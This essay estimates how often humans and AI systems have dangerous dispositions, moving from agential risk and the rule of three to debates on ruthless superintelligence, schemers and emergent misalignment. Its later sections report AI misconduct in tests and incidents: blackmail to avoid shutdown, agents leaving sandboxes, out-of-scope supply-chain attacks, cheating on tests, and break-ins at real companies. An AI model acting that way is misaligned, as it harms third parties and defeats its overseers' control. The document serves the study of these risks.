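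We can also make the opposite comparison, in which dispositions stay the same and power grows. According to Dutton et al. (2005), the twentieth century had more systematic slaughters than any other. It also had far more people to commit them and to die in them, so some increase was to be expected. It is hard to believe that people born after 1880 were naturally crueller than their great-grandparents. The biggest change was that governments had much greater reach, through railways, files and factories.

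Hitler, Stalin and Mao wanted to control all or part of the world, not end it. In *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres asked who would end it if they had the means. Torres calls the danger from such people "agential risk" and includes those who might destroy the world by accident. Torres then wrote two papers in 2018 that try to catalogue the individuals and groups who could pose this risk, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Who shapes global risk*. Torres argues that people who say they want to kill everyone should cause more concern as dangerous technologies become easier to get. A later chapter by Torres, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four possible aims, any of which would be catastrophic if achieved: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a worldwide or apocalyptic war, and causing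 human extinction.

There seems to be no good estimate of how many people want to cause catastrophic harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed just over a dozen people. The cult had money and trained chemists, but it was nowhere near able to end the world.

A dangerous agent needs both the disposition and the power, so the share of such people in the population is

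share with the disposition × chance that a person with the disposition gains the power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in a hundred would be willing to do catastrophic harm if able, and that one person in a million gains the ability. If willingness has no effect on who gains the ability, one person in a hundred million is a dangerous agent, or about 80 of the world's 8 billion people. If willing people are ten times as likely as others to gain the ability, there are about 800.

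Althaus and Baumann suspect that narcissistic and Machiavellian traits are more common among powerful people, because people with these traits tend to crave power and the traits may help them get it. The 2021 psychopathy review offers some support, having found a psychopathy rate of 12.9% in samples from organisations and companies, compared with 1.9% in the general community. But the higher figure comes from only three samples, totalling 668 managers, purchasing professionals and advertising agency staff, so it is weak evidence about heads of government.

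### No extinction in 117 billion births

Nobody born so far has caused human extinction. If each birth were an independent trial with the same chance p of producing someone who does, this record would put an upper limit on p. Under the statistical rule of three, an event that has not happened in n independent trials has a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its chance per trial.

The rule follows from the formula for N harmless minds. The chance of n trials without a single event is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and the upper bound is the value of p at which its chance falls to 5%:

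(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. For example, if 300 patients take a drug and none has a heart attack, the chance of a heart attack could still be as high as 1%. If the chance were any higher, the probability of seeing no heart attacks would have been less than 5%.

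For 117 billion births, the upper bound on the chance that any one person ends humanity is 3 ÷ 117,020,448,575, or about 2.6 in 100 billion. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that there were about 1.7 billion births between 2010 and 2022, or 140 million a year. At that rate, there would be 14 billion births in a century. If each carried a 2.6 in 100 billion chance, the chance of at least one person who ends humanity would be about 30%. So even on the most generous assumptions, the fact that no one has ended humanity so far cannot rule out a 30% risk in the next hundred years.

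Those assumptions are also badly wrong, starting with the idea that every birth was a real test. About 92% of the people in the Bureau's count were born by 1950, and most of them lived with no technology that could have killed everyone. A Bronze Age farmer who hated all mankind might have murdered his neighbours, but he could not have done much more. The fact that he caused no catastrophe doesn't show that he would have been safe with more powerful technology.

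The bound changes enormously when one counts something closer to a real test:

| What counts as a trial | Trials without an extinction | 95% upper bound per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Each birth up to 2022 | 117 billion | 2.6 in 100 billion |
| Each birth from 1950 to 2022 | 9.1 billion | 3.3 in 10 billion |
| Each year since 1945 | 81 | 3.7% |
| Each person able to start a nuclear war | 100 (a guess) | 3% |

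The last two rows are also generous, since a nuclear war might not kill everyone. But they show how little people have learned about what human beings do when they have the means to end the world. Even if 100 leaders have not ended the world, there could still be a 3% chance that the next one will.

People have caused mass death, though not human extinction, so the rule of three does not apply to mass death. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are three of the 117 billion people who have ever lived, or one in 39 billion. If a thousand rulers have had comparable power, which is a pure guess, those three are one in 333. Each fraction is correct for its own reference class, but the second is much more useful to someone deciding how much power to give a single person.

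Whether a person becomes catastrophically dangerous also depends on the times. Stalin (born 1878), Hitler (1889) and Mao (1893), three of the worst mass killers in history, were born within fifteen years of one another. Genetic coincidence is unlikely to explain this. Each came to power after wars and revolutions had broken an older order, and in calmer times each might have died in obscurity. A new weapon could likewise raise the risk from millions of people at once. When the same conditions affect the danger from many people, a billion births in a quiet period provide far fewer than a billion independent tests of how often humans become catastrophically dangerous.

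Another difficulty is that only survivors can look at the record. If a thousand species on different planets each had a 95% chance of destroying themselves before they developed statistics, about fifty would survive, and the statisticians of all fifty would find no extinction in their past. Survivors would find the same thing if the chance were 1%. On this view, a clean record is no evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed any other.

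Humanity's survival is probably at least some evidence that the danger of extinction was low, even though nobody could have lived to observe the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. She could not have observed her own death, but she would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. The same reasoning applies to humanity's survival. One reply is that the prisoner could have judged her chances before the shots, while nobody alive today was around to judge humanity's chances for most of its history. How much this survivorship bias matters is still in dispute. It is less serious for smaller disasters, such as the Black Death and both world wars, because they leave survivors to record them.

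### What carries over to artificial minds

The clearest lesson for AI is that a record of harmless behavior is only as informative as the opportunities for harm it covers. If a million AI systems have behaved well when they could do only minor harm, such as writing a rude email, they are like Bronze Age farmers, who had no means of causing a catastrophe. The relevant record is of systems that could have done great damage and did not, and it will always be much shorter. The cases in it are also even less independent than they are for humans, because copies of one model share their training.

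The percentages for humans do not apply to artificial minds. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised includes items on juvenile delinquency and broken parole, which make no sense for a machine, and no one has shown that a low score on a human personality test would mean the same thing in an AI system as in a person. The murder rate is no better an estimate, since it reflects human quarrels and gangs as well as human nature. Human tyrants also depended on thousands of people who might have refused to obey, and it is an open question whether a powerful artificial mind would need so much help.

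Even for people, these rates are useful mainly because each generation closely resembles the last. They would be a reasonable starting estimate for artificial minds only if those minds acquired their motives in a similar way to people.

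## Would artificial minds have more dangerous motives than children?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues with an imaginary optimist about superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Byrnes expects such a mind to lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its goals, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, unless somebody first invents a way to prevent it. The optimist finds this prediction bizarre. Almost none of the minds that anyone has dealt with, whether people or language models, are ruthless sociopaths, and the optimist asks why the next kind should be different.

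Byrnes answers that every mind comes from a particular process, not a random draw, and that two AI designs can differ as much as two animals, such as a frogfish and a human. The good behaviour of people and chatbots would be evidence from the wrong reference class if superintelligence came from a different process than they did.

### Imitation and search

Byrnes's argument runs roughly as follows:

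1. An AI that could run an innovative company for years, or found a new science, would keep choosing actions that almost never come up by chance. Something must explain how it finds them.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI does what a skilled human would do, because it learned by imitation, or it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will bring the preferred future about.
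3. Search of this kind is ruthless by default.
4. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so a superintelligence will have to rely on search.
5. So a superintelligence will be ruthless by default.

"Search" here includes both a chess program looking several moves ahead and a reinforcement learning system trying many actions and repeating those that earned a reward. Byrnes calls all of this consequentialism, by which he means a way of choosing actions, not the moral theory that Lenman attacked. The design he worries about most would learn a model of the world, use it to predict where each plan leads, and rate the predictions with a second learned component. He calls it "brain-like" because he thinks human brains work in much the same way.

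The third step is the most important. A search procedure keeps whichever plan scores best. Suppose a system's score is the probability that its user will be happy tomorrow. Cooking him dinner gives, say, 70%, finding him a better job gives 80%, and secretly drugging him gives 99%. The system will drug him unless the score penalises drugging. Its makers can add a penalty for lying, but they can only penalise the lies they notice, so the search will come to favour lies they miss.

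Byrnes points to a 2020 blog post by the AI company DeepMind on "specification gaming," in which systems meet an objective as literally written but in ways their designers never intended. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes a more familiar case, social media algorithms whose objective is to hold people's attention. Nobody programmed them to spread outrage, but they do so because frightening posts hold attention better than calm ones. These examples support the claim that search exploits gaps in a score. They are weaker evidence that the gaps lead to murder, since the systems were mostly playing simple games or choosing posts.

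Byrnes accepts that language models are not ruthless by default. He thinks they get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless. But he denies that imitation leads to superintelligence. Human brains have had the same design since the Pleistocene, and our ancestors had no library to learn from, yet humans went on to invent writing and science and build a world economy worth $100 trillion. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Writing in February 2026, he thought the models of the time could not have made comparable progress. If he is right, developers will reach superintelligence either with some other design or by adding a lot of search to language models, and he expects ruthlessness in both cases.

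Humans are a possible counterexample to this argument, because they plan, learn from rewards and have built a civilisation, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes replies that people evolved specific social instincts, which make them care about their friends, feel pride and want to fit in. He thinks AI developers could probably build something similar, but that nobody yet knows how. It might require a human body and a childhood at human speed. His prediction therefore depends on nobody solving this problem, which he is working on himself and on which he reports gradual progress.

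Several readers doubted that most people are so decent, and one mentioned the Belgian Congo and factory farming. Byrnes answered that a person who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not a ruthless sociopath. He described a retired hospice nurse, snowed in with her dying daughter, whose actions nobody will ever discover. She could torture her daughter out of curiosity, walk away and do the dishes, or comfort her. He predicts that more than 90% of people would comfort her. That is hard to dispute, but it is a reason to trust a mother with her daughter, and the Congo's rulers did not see its people as family. Byrnes agrees that an AI could be callous towards humans without being a sociopath. An artificial mind with ordinary human motives could therefore be dangerous if it saw people as outsiders.

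Other readers asked how Byrnes could know that there are only two ways to do impressive things. He replied that decades of research have found no third method that looks likely to lead to superintelligence. One reader proposed letting a language model think for a very long time, training it on its best conclusions, and repeating the process. Byrnes thinks that mistakes would get into the training data and that each round would build on them until the model was talking nonsense. To prevent this, developers would need an outside check on which ideas are good, and he thinks such a check amounts to an objective for the system to maximise.

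Byrnes is probably right that learning without any check would go wrong, but that doesn't mean every check produces a danger to people. A program that verifies mathematical proofs rewards only valid proofs, and a system could become very good at producing them without making any plans about people. Byrnes himself accepts using ruthless search to play chess and design chips. His argument is much stronger for a system that learns from checks such as whether its company makes money, because deceiving and harming people can be profitable.

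Another objection is that ruthlessness is a poor strategy. A reader wrote that if he only pretended to care about his partner and friends, and exploited them whenever he could, he would soon lose them, because people are good at reading one another and it is hard to keep up two stories. Byrnes thinks keeping up two stories is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss a television character and then the actor who plays her. He thinks lying exhausts people emotionally because most of them are not sociopaths, and that a mind without those emotions would not find it tiring. If so, an artificial mind would lack one of the ordinary restraints on human dishonesty, and its makers would have to rely more on catching its lies.

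### What a child brings to its upbringing

If social instincts make the difference, one response is to give an AI a good upbringing, as Turing proposed for his child machine. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this idea on the grounds that babies are not blank slates. A child who grows up among kind people tends to become kind because a human brain reacts to kindness in a particular way. Even the ability to become cruel depends on a predisposition in the brain. A chess program installed in a loving home would go on learning about chess, and a fish raised there would grow up to be a fish. Some people with psychopathy have siblings who were raised by the same parents and have an ordinary conscience, so even a fairly small difference in the brain can change what an upbringing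 achieves.

Their historical example is the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless New Soviet Man. They argue that it failed because human nature reasserted itself whatever the state taught. This is good evidence about people, but its implications for AI are less clear. Soviet teachers were working against evolved instincts. A language model starts training from random numbers, so it has no such instincts to reassert themselves. Whatever "nature" it has by the time developers begin teaching it to be helpful came mostly from human writing.

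Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this reply. They say that an AI trained to imitate people need not have the traits it imitates, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. That is true of drunkenness, which is a chemical state of the body, but less obviously true of dispositions. If a system did what a conscientious nurse would do in every situation, including new ones where harming the patient would be useful to it, the patient would be as safe as with the nurse. Such an imitation would be dangerous only if the system sometimes acted differently from the nurse, most likely in situations unlike any in its training data.

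### Counting possible minds

The worry about upbringing rests on an older claim, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky also make, that possible AI designs vary far more than human minds do. Even rulers as different as Stalin and Gorbachev both began as infants who needed someone to look after them. An AI need not have anything like that in its past, and being good at planning does not seem to require caring about people. Bostrom calls a general version of this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In his best-known story, which Gopnik retells, people give a powerful machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it eventually turns its human masters into paperclips too.

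The story shows at most that such a mind is possible. People often use a counting argument to conclude that one is likely. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: we are drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. For superintelligence, the Xs are the possible goals that are incompatible with human survival, and the Ys are the few that are compatible.

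Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that this kind of reasoning provides no evidence about trained systems. They respond mainly to a report by Joe Carlsmith about "schemers," AI systems that pretend to share their makers' aims during training to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to pretend, whereas a system that behaves well sincerely needs one of a few particular goals. There are therefore "more" schemers than sincere systems, so by the counting argument, training will usually produce a schemer.

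They answer with a parody. Suppose that developers train a neural network to add pairs of numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that assign some answer to every pair is

19,999^100,000,000,

which has about 430 million digits. In the experiment they discuss, the training set contained only 992 of the pairs. The number of rules that get all 992 right is

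19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which also has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these rules give wrong answers to nearly every other sum. If training chose evenly among them, no network would ever learn to add. In fact the networks do well on sums they have never seen.

Ordinary training can reach a good solution even when bad ones are not hard to find. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training scored 98.5%, although many bad solutions lay close to the good one it found.

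The mistake, in their view, is to treat every outcome as equally likely, which is the principle of indifference that Lenman attacked for similar reasons. What one needs is the weight of each goal, meaning how likely training is to produce it:

chance of a bad goal = total weight of bad goals ÷ total weight of all goals.

Suppose there are a million possible goals and only ten are safe. If all are equally likely, the chance of an unsafe one is 99.999%. If training makes each safe goal a million times as likely as each unsafe one, the chance falls to about 9%. The numbers of safe and unsafe goals are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which case we are in.

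Some commenters on the essay defended a corrected version of the argument. They would give more weight to simple goals, which seem easier for training to find, and then add up the weights. They still expect bad goals to have the larger total, because what people want from an AI is complicated and many simpler goals look similar during training. This version avoids the parody, since networks that can add follow a simpler rule than networks that memorise. But no one has measured the weights for anything as complicated as concern for human life, so the corrected argument relies on a guess about them.

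A small experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives some support to both sides. They trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. It had learned a simpler goal than the intended one, as the pessimists would expect. But when the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games, the system learned to go for the coin, rather than learning one of the countless stranger goals that would also have fitted the new games. The fix worked because the researchers knew what had gone wrong, which they might not know with a more capable system that had reason to hide it.

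Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained system contains a separate "goal" that the rest of it serves, which bears directly on Byrnes's third step. They imagine a hospital that uses a language model to propose plans for an operation and a second program to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect a very thorough search to end in nonsense rather than in blackmail or hacking. For example, the chosen plan might have staff clean the operating room over and over and never operate, because the second program scores plans only by their resemblance to past safe plans and would give the highest score to an exaggerated version of them. The patient would still die, but the system would not be trying to take over the hospital.

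This is a good reason to expect weak systems' failures to look stupid. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which by definition would no longer mistake endless cleaning for surgery. A system that can run a company for years must be able to tell plans that work from plans that only look good, and Byrnes's argument is about what such a system would do with that ability.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability isn't enough to show that the probability is low, and they also rely on briefer claims about training. For example, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it detects a subtle sign that it can get away with misbehaving. Their estimate also excludes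 dangerous motives that involve no pretence. Byrnes can accept most of what they say about counting, since he agrees that nobody picks minds at random.

### Learning values from rewards and from care

Pope's account of how minds acquire values also suggests that artificial minds are more manageable than children. He rejects the comparison pessimists often draw between training an AI and evolution, which selected people for having descendants and ended up with people who like ice cream and use contraception. He argues that evolution shaped only the brain's reward circuits, which it could adjust only from one generation to the next, and that each person learned what to want during his own life. Someone wants ice cream because eating it set off those circuits, and if it never had, he wouldn't seek it out. AI developers choose the rewards themselves and can change them whenever they like. Pope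 therefore advises them not to reward AI systems for doing bad things.

Critics find this advice rather empty because most of the problem is knowing which actions are bad. Developers often use a second AI to give the rewards, and nobody knows exactly what it rewards. If it cannot distinguish an honest answer from a lie that sounds honest, it rewards both. Still, Pope and Byrnes agree that people learn their values from rewards during their lifetimes. But Byrnes thinks that children are born with a very unusual set of rewards, which leads people to care about one another, and that no engineer yet knows how to write an equivalent for an AI.

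Gopnik says that people have always faced the problem of creating intelligent beings who share their values, because they have children. Caregivers pass on the goals and discoveries of earlier generations. They also protect children while the children experiment and arrive at their own goals, which may suit a changed world better than their parents' did. She thinks the results have, by and large, served the human community, "at least, so far." Her column dates from the time of GPT-3, when she could still call a fully intelligent robot far off, but her main point does not depend on that.

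She doesn't think we should want an obedient machine. A system clever enough to be useful may need to set its own goals, and she compares an obedient one to a Stepford wife, who suppresses her own goals and persuades others that she is doing what they want. She thinks that caring for someone means extending your own interests to include theirs, as a father does with an infant, rather than striking a bargain between equals. She suggests that people may one day have to treat artificial minds this way, like the characters in Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, who bring up intelligent programs and have to decide when to let them go.

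Gopnik's proposal has a strong record, since caregiving has produced nearly all decent adults, but those adults all began as human infants. When a teenager rejects her parents' religion or politics, she adopts other human values, and she usually still cares if her brother gets hurt. Letting children go is safe partly because these human tendencies remain after they reject their parents' teaching. Whether anything similar would remain in an artificial mind depends on how it was made, and there is some evidence about this for language models.

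### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, thinks that language models take on human motives, but he is still worried. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he rejects a common argument for expecting catastrophe. The argument is that power is useful for almost any task, so a system that learns to do many tasks will learn to seek power in all of them, and will then seek it in the real world at our expense. Amodei thinks people who reason this way mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He says they also assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas the models Anthropic studies pick up a wide variety of humanlike motives from text, and later training seems mostly to select among these.

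Yudkowsky objects to that description of his side, and denies that even the paperclip machine was meant to be monomaniacal. *On the Adolescence of Technology* defends Amodei against the charge of attacking a straw man. The number of goals probably doesn't matter much. A system with a hundred goals would be as dangerous as one with a single goal if none of the hundred gave any weight to human life. Whether the goals came from human beings matters a good deal more, and this is where Amodei and the pessimists substantially disagree.

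He denies that misalignment, a lasting difference between the goals an AI pursues and those its makers or society want it to pursue, is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles." But he thinks it has a real chance of happening, because training is complicated and many odd things can go wrong. A model that has read a great deal of science fiction about AI rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves extinction for what it does to animals, a more extreme conclusion than Benatar's misanthropy leads him to. It might believe that it is in a video game that it wins by eliminating the other players, or simply have a violent or paranoid personality. Anthropic and other companies have already seen milder misbehaviour in tests.

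Most of these dangers come from human writing, so a mind that takes its motives from people is not necessarily safe. Amodei himself makes the comparison with upbringing. People learn as children not to harm others, and most follow the rule, but some do not, because of their brains, mistreatment, an obsession or a bad environment. He fears that an AI could become a much more powerful version of such a person. On this view, the chance p of a harmful disposition might be no higher for a well-trained artificial mind than for a child, whereas Byrnes thinks p is close to one for any superintelligence that developers build with current methods.

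### Will human-like motives survive more training?

All of these writers could agree that language models have so far learned much of their behaviour from human text. The main question is whether human-like dispositions survive when developers add a great deal of reinforcement learning. If they do, humans are a reasonable reference class for artificial minds, and the optimist in the dialogue has a point. Otherwise, further training will remove the resemblance the optimist relies on.

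Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the fullest case that the dispositions are more than superficial. They work at Anthropic and so have a stake in the question, but they lay out the evidence on both sides. In their account, a model that learns to predict human text must learn to simulate many kinds of character, much as a novelist does. Later training selects one character, which they call the Assistant, and refines it. So when developers reward an answer, they also teach the model what sort of person would give it.

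The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. The model began to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. When the requests explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned to write the same code but did not become malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches him to bully, and praising him for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches him to act. Other researchers found a pattern of activity inside a model that had turned malicious in this way. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers could increase or reduce the malice by strengthening or weakening the pattern.

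The same internal machinery that represents bad characters in stories also helps cause the model's own bad behaviour. This counts against Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with imitating a drunk, because it means the imitation goes deeper than outward behaviour. Marks and colleagues warn, though, that researchers may find human-like patterns more often simply because these are easier to recognise. A model's character may also be built from human traits and still be much easier to overturn than a person's, since a teenager who hands in careless code, unlike the model, does not usually conclude that he is a villain.

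Reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples to learn from. In 2017 DeepMind reported a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues think that a model that has already learned many human characters will tend to reuse them, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They think this tendency could weaken as developers do more training, particularly for work that no human has ever done, such as running hundreds of factories directly. They add that developers greatly increased this kind of training during 2025 and that their account still seemed to predict models' behaviour as well as before, though this is an impression from working with the models rather than a measurement.

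Byrnes would not expect the effect to have appeared yet. He thinks that a system able to invent whole new sciences would have to keep learning from its own discoveries, until these made up almost everything it had learned. If H is the amount it learned from human text and S the amount it has learned since from its own search, the human share is

H ÷ (H + S).

The share is 10% when S is nine times H and 1% when S is ninety-nine times H. One reader, who thought a good character was more likely than not to last, suggested that developers could keep training it. If that training made up 5% of every new round, its share would never drop below 5%.

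Nobody knows how large a share of the training would be enough. A small share can have a large influence, as in the coin game, where a couple of percent of the examples settled what the system pursued. But in that game the right goal was also the rewarded one. A system that repeatedly earned more by deceiving its customers would learn one lesson from its character training and the opposite lesson from the rest of its training.

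*Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. Byrnes has at least said what would surprise him. He would "definitely" be confused if a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no human text, turned out not to be ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model was still not ruthless after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language.

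Byrnes's third case concerns whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. Several papers from 2025 suggest that it mainly brings out answers the original model could already have given. If the original model would find a solution once in a thousand attempts, reinforcement learning may only have made that solution more frequent, but if it would find it once in 10^100 attempts, the trained model must have learned something that imitation did not supply. Byrnes says he might be confused if such learning became normal and models stayed harmless. He adds that this would fall short of changing his mind, since he might find another explanation.

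Byrnes's view would gain support if models behaved less like humans as they received more reinforcement learning. To test this, researchers could give copies of one model trained on human text different amounts of reinforcement learning, on hard tasks whose rewards take no account of kindness, and then put each copy in new situations where it would gain by harming someone. If the copies with the most training did the most harm, and the patterns inside them that represent human characters no longer predicted their behaviour, this would count heavily for Byrnes. If even the most heavily trained copies refrained from harm, for reasons researchers could trace to those same patterns, this would favour Amodei and the optimist. Good behaviour alone would be weaker evidence, because a ruthless system would also behave well if it suspected a test.

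## How often do the AI systems built so far act dangerously?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what existing systems have done when they had a chance to cause harm. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of the runs an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet without authorisation. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

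### What counts as one case

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that is only one of several base rates that we can take from the same exercise. A run is a single attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the last action. Two models did everything that AISI objected to: Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Sol, made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. AISI's totals give these rates:

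| What counts as a case | Cases with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A run of any model | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| A run of Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| A run of GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| A run of one of the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| A model | 2 of 7 | 29% |

By the rule of three, even the result of zero in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 7%, which is more than twice the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

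The ten bad runs were also not independent. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one agent. That agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files for them to reuse. Later agents found and used these. Treating the ten runs as independent would make the 8% estimate look more precise than it is.

How often AI systems act dangerously depends on whether one counts designs, copies or runs. The choice of unit is easier with people, because each person has one body, one character and one life. A developer trains a design, such as Mythos 5, and there are only dozens of the most capable designs. Customers use a great many copies of each, which together carry out billions of runs. Suppose that a design has a one-in-a-million chance of doing serious harm in each run, and that the runs are independent. A copy that does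 a thousand runs has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm at least once. A million such copies do a billion runs, of which about a thousand will cause serious harm. One could therefore truthfully call the design 99.9999% harmless per run, 99.9% harmless per copy, or practically certain to do serious harm across all its copies.

The unit matters just as much when we compare AI systems with people. On the rough estimate given earlier, one person in 280 kills somebody during a life of 70 years, which averages about one in seven million per day. A rate per run lower than one in 280 would not show that AI systems are safer than people, because a run is much shorter than a life. Runs also vary enormously in length. Some produce a single short answer, while those in which Anthropic's models broke into other companies' systems each took about 10 to 34 hours.

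The best unit to count depends on who is deciding what. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet cares about the chance that this run will go wrong. A developer who trains and releases a design takes on the risk from all of its runs at once. That makes the design the best unit for a comparison with the decision to have a child, but it is also the unit with the fewest cases.

### Behaviour that researchers set out to provoke

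The highest rates come from experiments that researchers designed to bring out bad behaviour. In one of these, the insecure-code experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a few unrelated questions the researchers had selected, compared with none for the original model. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. A version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

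Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, confirm that the effect is broad but uneven across questions. They varied the learning schedule to look for a way to train a model on the narrow task without changing its general behaviour, but found no good one that fitted the training examples equally well. They also recorded the activity inside models as they read the test questions before the narrow training. These recordings could help predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The flawed examples may therefore act partly on differences that already existed in the models.

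These percentages measure how often a model answers badly if someone trains it on this material and then asks it these questions. To estimate the chance that a developer will produce a malicious model by accident, we would have to multiply them by the chance that the developer accidentally does something equivalent to this training, which would make the result much smaller. The experiment also measures only what a model says, and a model that praises tyranny in answer to a question has not harmed anyone.

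Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, where they had access to email and could act on their own. In the best-known scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and several models from other companies did so in about 80%. The report found that models from every major developer tested were willing to do something harmful in at least some cases. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

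If both of these are right, then the same models had a blackmail rate near 100% in one setting and near zero in the other. In the first, the researchers had arranged for the model to face a threat, to know a guilty secret it could use and to have few other ways of protecting itself. Very few office assistants will ever be in that position, but the experiment shows that these models' ordinary good behaviour did not come from an unconditional refusal to harm people.

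Minor rule-breaking is common even when researchers have not set up such a dramatic choice. AISI checked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating on its hacking tests, which have clear rules and an intended solution. According to The Decoder, all five cheated, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). Taking a forbidden shortcut in a test is very different from hurting somebody, so a base rate for "misbehaviour" that combined the two would be a poor measure of danger.

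AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in a simulation that put no real system at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack, which corrupts software other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks were outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. When it rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

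The 29.2% is harder to interpret because Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Some of those attacks might not have happened if a person had replied. AISI's own main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

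Astra behaved more dangerously than Sol in AISI's simulation but more safely in OpenAI's tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one evaluation, while Astra never did. OpenAI also tested both models in realistic browsing and office work, and judged Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions. These results are compatible because a model's rate of misbehaviour varies with the kind of situation it is in.

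### Break-ins at real companies

Some of the most informative cases happened by mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In one case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published a harmful package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

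The conditions were unusual. Anthropic had instructed the models to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. It had also told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. None of the models had the safeguards Anthropic adds before release.

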